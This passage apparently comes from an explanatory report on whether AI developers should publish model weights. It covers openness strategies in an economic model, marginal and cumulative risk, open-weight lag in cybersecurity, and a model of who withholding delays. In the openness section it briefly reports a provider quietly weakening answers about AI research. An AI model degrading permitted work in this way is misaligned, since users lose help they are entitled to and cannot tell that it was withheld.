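Some invented figures show how the incumbent's choice depends on learning. Suppose that in the second period both developers charge the same fee, and that it would cost $100,000 to adapt the incumbent's model without experience and $90,000 to adapt the rival's. Full openness would cut the cost of adapting the rival's model by $30,000, and partial openness would cut it by proportionally less.

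| What experience saves | Cost of staying | Greatest openness that keeps the customer | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $95,000 | The customer leaves anyway | Harvest |
| $15,000 | $85,000 | About 17% | Defend |
| $25,000 | $75,000 | 50% | Defend |
| $37,000, after a low first-period fee | $63,000 | 90% | Dominate |

In the first row, the incumbent can't keep the customer at an acceptable price, so it has no reason to restrict openness. It opens fully to encourage use now and charges a high fee while it can. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest. Once learning makes the customer worth keeping, the incumbent still charges the high fee but restricts openness so that the rival's model doesn't become too easy to adopt. They call this strategy Defend. The incumbent can relax the restriction as learning grows stronger.

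When learning is stronger still, the incumbent lowers its first-period fee. The tutoring company then uses the model more, gains more experience and becomes harder to lure away, so the incumbent can be more open. It earns back the discount in the second period. Xu and colleagues call this Dominate. Openness therefore starts high, drops sharply as learning grows stronger, and then rises again without becoming complete.

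If a law required full openness, as in the last row of the table, the rival's model would cost only $60,000 to adapt. That is $3,000 less than staying, so the customer would leave. The incumbent would no longer gain from a discount meant to build loyalty, and would charge the high fee from the start. The tutoring company might then invest less in its chatbot despite having better tools. If the worse chatbot cost the public more than $3,000 of value in the first period, the law would do more harm than good. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

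The trap depends on experience with one model being hard to transfer to another. If half of the $37,000 saving also applied to the rival's model, the incumbent could keep the customer only by limiting openness to about 28%. A discount would then win less loyalty, and a law that made the incumbent abandon it would do less damage. Xu and colleagues find that the trap can disappear. Cursor already combines models from several developers, so some customers may have little experience that is useful with only one developer's models.

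Xu and colleagues' model also helps to explain Meta's position in 2024. They find that a company chooses full openness when it makes both the language model and the product and is committed to using its own model, because it won't switch to another supplier. Meta used Llama in its own apps, so openness didn't threaten its main business. Once Meta began selling Muse Spark to other companies, it had customers who could switch.

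This economic model covers profit and competition, with no criminals, victims or safety filters. We can use it to explain why a developer might restrict openness even if its product were harmless, but not to decide whether a dangerous AI model should be open. Full openness is also a deliberately extreme case. The EU's AI Act and California's transparency law require companies to disclose some information, but not everything that would help a competitor's customers.

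### What withholding achieves when others publish

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds little risk if a search engine or another free model does the same. To show marginal risk, an evaluator has to identify a threat, examine the existing ways to carry it out and the existing defences, and measure how much risk the new model adds.

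OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both used this reasoning when they compared their models with other open ones, and DeepSeek's L1 level is based on it. It's a sensible way to judge one release, but small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If ten developers in turn publish a model 5% more dangerous than the strongest available, the last model is 63% more dangerous than the strongest one available at the start. Each developer could truthfully say that it had added very little. DeepSeek's policy addresses this by recording a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

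The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months in cybersecurity. An API provider that blocks attackers from using a new hacking ability may therefore keep it from them for about that long. This delay can be valuable to defenders. Mozilla fixed its 271 Firefox flaws in less time than that, while few people had access to Mythos Preview.

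The lag could shrink, however. If OpenAI published Astra's weights, the lag behind Astra would fall to zero, and distillation may shorten it too. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it beat every rival on a leaderboard for front-end web development, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Moonshot published the full weights eleven days later. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed this.

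Withholding also delays people who would use the model for defence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal a model, distil it or buy access through intermediaries. Distributed defenders, such as the many volunteers who maintain free software, often lack those routes. Opportunists misuse whatever is cheap and easy to get.

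In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and defenders after about 1.43 years. The times are random, so a defender still gets one first about 42% of the time. Publishing the weights at once would give everybody the ability immediately. The table shows the probability that each group would still lack a substitute at each date if the developer withheld the weights. This probability is also the share of the model's usefulness that publication would add at that date.

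| Time after the decision | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists with no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 62% | 70% | 100% |
| One year | 39% | 50% | 100% |
| Two years | 15% | 25% | 100% |

If a model is equally useful to defenders and sophisticated adversaries, publishing its weights gives defenders more than it gives those adversaries at every date. But opportunists gain the most, and publication may do lasting damage because nobody can recall the weights. Whether to publish depends on how much good or harm each group would do.

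Suppose that, after a year, full access would produce 4 units of benefit for defenders, 2 units of harm from sophisticated adversaries and half a unit of harm from opportunists. Publication then produces about 2 units of benefit and 1.3 of harm. Nobody can measure the lasting damage well. If it adds half a unit of harm, publication comes out slightly ahead, but if it adds one unit, the developer should withhold the weights.

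Commey also considers giving selected defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, and publishing the weights afterwards. The head start works only if the defenders deploy their protection before publication and before adversaries find a substitute. If deployment takes three months on average, a three-month head start has about a 57% chance of success in the baseline, and a six-month one about 74%. Even an unlimited head start would reach only about 81%, because adversaries may find a substitute first.

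Commey compares controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions, and finds that each is the best policy under some assumptions. Safeguards on open weights can still be useful because they deter opportunists who won't bother to remove them, but they also hinder honest users.

The argument that withholding mostly delays defenders also depends on adversaries being able to get a substitute faster. If their substitute is another company's open-weight model, defenders can download it on the same day. Commey treats the two groups' waiting times as independent, which leaves out releases that reach both groups at once. The open-weight lag in cybersecurity is only four to seven months, so both groups may often get the ability from such a release. Adversaries would then gain an advantage mainly from what they could steal or copy before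 the release.

A private developer may not make the choice that is best for society. In Commey's account, it weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it bears, as in the earlier rule for safety filters. An API provider may keep a model closed because it sells access, and a cloud company may publish one because it sells computing, even when the opposite choice would be better for the public.

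### The case for openness

API access gives the provider power over honest customers as well as criminals. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours of a government order, and the tutoring company would have lost its chatbot if it had depended on that model. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can keep using the model, and no provider can raise its price or quietly weaken its answers, as Anthropic did for some requests about AI research.

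Open weights also avoid much of the conflict between monitoring and privacy. A bank that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to ask whether Anthropic or Amazon will read its records, because neither receives them. The security engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 used a company that hosted it in the EU, but he could have rented it elsewhere or run it himself. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper models that customers can host and adapt. This competition makes it harder for either company to impose restrictions that serve only itself.

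Publishing weights also helps safety research, because researchers can look inside an open model, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments without asking the company for permission or fearing a ban. *Deep Ignorance* depended on complete control over a model's training, which no API provides. Thinking Machines Lab adds that all models carry their makers' assumptions and biases, and that open weights let other people inspect and revise those assumptions and biases.

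The strongest security argument for publishing weights is that it reaches defenders whom no provider would think to invite to a programme like Glasswing. Commey points out that additional maintainers bring knowledge of different software, languages and local conditions, so a thousand scattered defenders may find flaws that one large team with a thousand copies of the model would miss. DeepSeek similarly argues that society depends less on any single system when people can adapt defences themselves.

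These benefits are large for models whose dangerous abilities are already widely available, and withholding such models protects almost nobody. The benefits are unlikely to justify releasing a model that would give many people a new way to cause mass death. Developing a defence might take years, as Amodei pointed out for biology, and neither competition nor privacy would make up for an epidemic. Most releases fall between these cases, and a developer can decide whether to publish only by testing what a hostile user could do with the weights.

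An API provider could also publish its older models once stronger open ones exist, because the added risk would be very small. When OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, it had still not published the much weaker GPT-3. Fear of misuse can hardly explain that. OpenAI may have worried about revealing its methods, private or copyrighted text people might extract from the model, or the work of supporting it. But those are reasons to protect the company, and they would apply even if GPT-3 were harmless.
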